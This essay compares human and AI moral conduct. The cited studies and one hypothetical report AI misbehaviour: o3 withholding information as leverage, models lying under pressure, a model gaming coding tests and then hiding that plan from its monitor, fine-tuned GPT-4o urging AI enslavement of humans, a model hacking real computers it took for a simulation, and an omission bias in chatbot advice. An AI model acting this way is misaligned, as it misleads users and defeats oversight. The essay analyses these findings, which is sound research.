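Even if intelligence says little about how good a person is, reasoning might have improved whole societies over centuries. Peter Singer argued for this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who live in groups have to justify their behaviour to each other. "Because it benefits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that others could accept. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than their neighbours', it becomes hard to explain why a neighbour should count more than a foreigner, or why being human should matter so much when animals also suffer. Singer thought that people who start reasoning this way may reach conclusions they never expected or wanted.

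In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker suggested that improvements in abstract thinking helped to reduce violence and prejudice. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, with the largest gains on questions that require abstract thought. Pinker suggested that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it easier to imagine being in someone else's position. He cited a British study in which children who had higher IQ scores at ten held less racist and more egalitarian views at thirty.

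The timing doesn't fit very well. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, a century before anyone gave an intelligence test, and scores rose during the same decades as two world wars and the Holocaust. Other changes in richer countries, such as more schools, more trade and stronger police forces, could also have reduced violence. Aaronson's argument that education improves people's goals has the same difficulty.

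Some very intelligent people have also served atrocious causes. Before the main Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders. All of them scored above 100, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, endorsed Nazism.

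These cases prove that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, but they are only weak evidence against a tendency for more intelligent people to be morally better. Any large government selects able people for its senior positions, so the leaders of a murderous one will usually be intelligent too. To learn whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to support the regime, we would have to compare intelligent Germans with other Germans rather than look only at the leaders' test scores. The cases do show how much more harm people can do when they are good at organising it.

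People can also use reasoning to defend immoral practices. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people are slaves by nature. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal and called slavery a moral evil, so he had followed Singer's argument to its conclusion, but he owned hundreds of slaves and freed very few of them.

Singer's account is most plausible when people have to justify themselves to those they are harming. Slave owners seldom had to justify themselves to the people they enslaved. Several American states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and after Frederick Douglass escaped and published an account of his enslavement, he had to flee to Britain to avoid recapture.

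## Do more capable AI models behave better?

Larger language models tend to give more consistent moral advice than smaller ones, but more capable models are not reliably more cooperative or more honest. In the widest comparison of how models treat others, knowing which company trained a model predicted its behaviour better than knowing its size or reasoning ability.

### A preference for doing nothing

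Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 American adults and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and in these the models had a much stronger omission bias than people. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over acting, even when acting might help more people.

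The models were also more altruistic when helping required no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when helping required action, but chose to help 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. On these figures, a model would almost always tell you to stay in a job you hate that helps a lot of people, but might tell you only half the time to leave a job you like for one that helps just as many.

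The models also leaned towards answering "no". The questions "Was I wrong to do this?" and "Was I wrong not to do this?" should lead to matching verdicts. People's verdicts differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

These biases seem to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text and the one trained further on data from psychology experiments showed neither bias, but the chatbot version showed both strongly. Training it to behave well apparently made its moral judgements less consistent.

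It is debatable whether omission bias is a fault. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who holds this view could consistently refuse to push a stranger into danger and feel no duty to stop an accident. But a chatbot that advises against acting in nearly every difficult case will sometimes tell people to stand by when they could easily help.

### Larger models are more consistent

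Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for omission bias in *OMIT the Action* by describing each of 218 dilemmas in two ways. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. A friend who is with you knows how to kill it humanely.

| | Your friend waits for you to decide | Your friend will kill the deer unless you object |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Will you stop your friend? |
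| **Yes** | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| **No** | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

A model that prioritizes ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and a model that rules out the killing should do the opposite. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model accepts whatever would have happened anyway. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

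In all three model families the researchers compared, the larger model had less omission bias. The rate fell from 55% to 30% in Google's Gemma 3, from 49% to 11% in Meta's Llama 3.1, and from 27% to 17% in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers had selected dilemmas likely to produce the bias. The average rate across eight models was 30% on the selected dilemmas but 17% on a random sample from the full set.

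Newer models weren't always more consistent. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave matching answers to 85% of the dilemmas, compared with 82% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73% for the newer Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 showed omission bias in 12% of cases and action bias in 15%. Gemini 2.0 Flash would have looked nearly unbiased on a test of omission bias alone, where its rate of 6% was one of the lowest, but it showed action bias in 23% of cases.

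Reasoning helped if it came before the answer. When the researchers told models to think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, although action bias rose from 6% to 14%. When they asked for a tentative answer first and then the best case against it, omission bias rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already said "no" uses its later reasoning to justify doing nothing.

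Larger models are therefore better at recognising the same choice in different words, but this doesn't show that they choose well, because a model that always let the deer suffer would also get a perfect score on the test.

Some researchers instead measure how closely models agree with people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. It found that the larger openly available models were fairly close to human judgements, but updates to a model didn't reliably bring it closer.

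Agreement with people is a doubtful measure of goodness, though. In the original study of these dilemmas, people preferred to save physically fit pedestrians over unfit ones. In an earlier test, most models preferred to save the unfit ones, and it isn't obvious that the people were right.

The models' preferences may also be unstable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave these dilemmas to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of its apparent moral preferences. Larger models may be steadier, but a researcher who used only one set of labels couldn't tell whether they were.

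### Reasoning models keep their money

Advice about a dilemma costs a model nothing. In a social dilemma, a model at least has points to lose. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. Each model played a single round of the public goods game and of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. This is how often they cooperated:

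| | Public goods: no reasoning | Public goods: reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1** | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| **Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek: V3 and R1** | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking** | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

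Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every model family tested, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating nearly every time, so a model can reason at length and still contribute to the shared pool.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how much they reason. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the decision into steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, which is better evidence that reasoning itself changed the choice. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The reasoning may have lowered cooperation by introducing a selfish goal that nobody had given the model.

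The reasoning model o1 was also less likely to punish unfair behavior. When it saw one player treat another unfairly, it gave up points to punish the offender in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 tended to avoid spending its own points on other players, whether to help them or to enforce fairness, and wasn't hostile to them.

Groups of selfish players do badly over time. In ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less in later rounds, and groups with more o1 players earned less.

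Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Each player started every round with 20 tokens, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. If all seven players were in the same group, each token a player contributed returned only 0.23 tokens (1.6 / 7) to that player.

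The researchers called a player a free-rider if it gave five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini was a free-rider 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. GPT-4o and the three other ordinary models never were.

OpenAI's o3-mini, however, gave more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It also punished others more relative to how often it rewarded them. Each punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three, so o3-mini's total earnings fell from about 660 tokens at low effort to 554 at high. At the high setting, most players gave generously, but nearly a third gave almost nothing.

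Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, which could explain both patterns. If so, reasoning models should more often choose whichever option, cooperating or defecting, has the higher payoff. This resembles the finding that intelligence helps people see when cooperating benefits them.

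Some evidence from newer models fits this account. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. The reasoning models also cooperated about one and a half times as often with partners who had a good reputation as with partners who had a bad one.

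### Similar skill, different conduct

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Some tested strategic skill, such as bidding in auctions, guessing what others will guess, and coordinating with a partner. Others tested cooperation and trust.

Affonso found that the models were about equally good at the strategic games. Their scores typically differed from the average by about 6% for coordination and 11% for strategic depth (coefficients of variation of 0.06 and 0.11). But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

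Two of the most capable models in the study treated their partners differently, which suggests that ability alone doesn't determine values. The difference was clearest in the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten.

Claude may have some concern for fairness that doesn't depend on future rewards. Affonso notes that Claude mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in the last round, but he can't rule out that it didn't think about the game ending. Whichever is true, a skilled strategist can end up with either policy. This fits the orthogonality thesis, though only for the narrow range of goals that a few companies have trained into their models.

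The models can't be compared as precisely as the headline range of 1.5% to 71.5% suggests. Affonso ran two experiments. In one, 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played against each other and against fixed strategies. In the other, nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

A model that returns favours will cooperate more if its partners do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If its partners cooperated in 75% of rounds, we would expect it to cooperate in about 71% (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 4.5). If they cooperated in only 30%, we would expect it to cooperate in about 31%, even though its disposition would be the same.

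Differences in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated. But they could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models, which cooperated about 70% of the time. Affonso suggests that this gap shows cooperation rising with ability, but it is weak evidence because the two groups were in different experiments.

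Cooperation also changed between generations, in opposite directions at different companies. It rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline didn't extend to all of OpenAI's newer models. Capability rose at both companies, so we couldn't have used it to predict whether cooperation would rise or fall.

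Another ranking follows developers more than ability. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The models reached the best outcome for everyone in 61% of cases. Anthropic's models did best on average. Meta's came second, although they were not the second most capable in the world, and OpenAI's came third. Google, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok models ranked lower.

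The differences might grow when many models interact. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that a model can score very well on standard tests but still produce strategies that undermine cooperation in large groups. When agents copied whichever strategy earned the most, everyone in large groups tended to do poorly.

### When helping costs nothing

In all these games, a selfish player has a reason not to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. They told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate with the others.

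A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for what it needed and sending whatever others requested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models on cooperation and found a correlation of 0.16 between general capability and performance. They conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to establish this. By the standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment does show that a capable model can fail badly at an easy form of cooperation.

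A model could fail because it was unable to do the job or because it didn't share information. To separate the two causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system automatically answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it was good at asking for information and completing tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%, compared with 91% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

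The agents' private notes may explain why. About 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for because the other agents could also share information without losing anything.

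The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues classify it as unwilling to share because it reached only 17% when the system made the requests. But in the ordinary version it answered 95% of requests and reached 50%. An unwilling model wouldn't have shared so freely. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests confused it.

Small changes to incentives and instructions greatly increased the number of tasks o3 completed. A $1,000 bonus for each piece of information sent, when a completed task was worth $10,000, nearly tripled the number. Explicit instructions to ask for what it needed, send what others requested, and submit finished tasks raised it by 83%.

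### Bad values or a different reading of the task?

A model that defects in an abstract game may be selfish, or it may be treating the game as a problem in game theory. The textbook answer to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and a student who gives that answer in an economics exam isn't revealing a bad character. Reasoning models may be especially likely to treat the game as a problem with one correct answer, because developers train them on many such problems.

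Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation varied greatly with the setting. It cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated 8.3% of the time overall and at most 18.5% in any round, including the first. A selfish player has more reason to cooperate in Affonso's version, because it will play the same partner for ten rounds. The model's values can hardly have changed between the two experiments, so something about the presentation must have changed how it interpreted the task.

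Many of these experiments don't give the model a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left one out to see what the models would do by default. This is reasonable to study because people often give AI agents incomplete instructions. But a model that receives only rules and a list of payoffs has to infer a goal, and getting as many points as possible is a sensible inference.

This excuse is weaker for o3 in the experiment on costless helping, because its instructions said to maximise the group's revenue. However, o3 did better when the researchers spelled out the steps, which suggests that it wasn't trying to make the group fail. It seems to have treated the task as a negotiation, although the rules didn't call for one.

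Cooperation can also depend on how a model interprets the task. Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 simulated agents, in which groups of four drew supplies from a shared store. Under the pilot's design, taking more didn't harm anyone else. In one version, agents needed to take at least 13.75 units per period on average to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agents averaged 13.4, and 22% of them went bankrupt.

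Downes and colleagues interpret this as the agents following a familiar script about sharing, regardless of the real payoffs. The agents might also have been sincerely trying to leave enough for others, since the prompt described a shared store and they couldn't see that their restraint was pointless. Because a model may have misread the game, we should be as careful about counting cooperation as evidence of good values as we would be about counting defection as evidence of bad ones.

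The distinction may not matter much to someone who relies on an AI agent. If a company's purchasing agent ruins a good relationship with a supplier, the company loses the supplier whether the agent was selfish or thought it was solving a puzzle. But the distinction does matter for fixing the problem, because a clearer instruction may be enough to correct a misreading, but wouldn't be enough for a model that understood what people wanted and didn't care.

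### Does honesty rise with capability?

Early tests seemed to show that more capable models were also more ethical and truthful. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined what those tests measured by calculating a general capability score for many models and comparing it with their scores on safety tests. Scores on several well-known tests of ethics and truthfulness closely tracked general capability.

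This is because many of those tests measure knowledge. One asks questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A model that knows more will give more true answers, but this doesn't make it more honest, just as knowing more about medicine doesn't make a doctor more honest than a patient. More capable models did worse on some other safety tests. For example, they knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon.

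The MASK benchmark, which Ren and others released in 2025, measures honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers ask a model a question in several neutral ways to find out what it believes. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as acting as the spokesperson for a company with something to hide. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answers, so a model that repeats a false belief is mistaken but hasn't lied.

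Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest, and models trained with more computation tended to lie somewhat more. Many leading models often lied under pressure, although they did well on older tests of truthfulness.

The objection about reading the task applies here too. If a user tells a model to play a spokesperson, its false statements may be obedience or acting rather than deceit. But an honest human spokesperson would refuse to lie to a customer, and a company could give a real chatbot the same instructions. Affonso cites experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, while people complied with 42%.

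Training can also teach a model to hide its intentions without making it behave better. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it eventually learned to hide them and went on cheating. Someone who read only the model's reasoning might have thought its behaviour had improved.

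### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Comparing models can't fully separate the effects of capability and training, because models differ in both. An experiment that changes the training of a single model separates them better. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with security flaws, without any warning.

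The training included nothing about ethics or people, but the model changed in many other ways. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice, and tried to deceive users. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some other models, the rate was as high as 50%.

The researchers also trained a model on the same unsafe code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a computer security class. This model didn't turn bad, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The first model seems to have learned something more general from its examples, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

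A few thousand coding examples can't have made GPT-4o much more or less intelligent. Its conduct changed drastically while its ability stayed roughly the same, which is hard to explain if ability determines conduct. The finding also suggests that different kinds of good behaviour are connected in these models, so training a model to behave well in one area might improve its behaviour in others. Developers would still have to do that training, because greater ability alone wouldn't have the same effect.

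### When a simulation turns out to be real

Good conduct also depends on what a model believes about its situation. Suppose testers ask a very capable model to break into some computers and tell it that everything is a simulation. They have accidentally connected it to the internet. The model finds signs that the computers are real, but it dismisses this evidence and breaks in.

The model's ability makes things worse, since a less capable model would probably fail to break in. The testers' mistake only partly excuses the model. If a director tells an actor that a house is a film set, the actor isn't to blame for breaking the first window, but he should stop when he sees a frightened family inside.

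The model may have been wrong in what it believed or in what it did, and it could have made either mistake without the other. Suppose that 99% of tests like this one really are simulations, and that the signs it found are 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A model that weighed the evidence perfectly would still conclude that it was probably in a simulation. It should stop anyway, because finishing a test doesn't justify a 17% chance of breaking into a stranger's computers.
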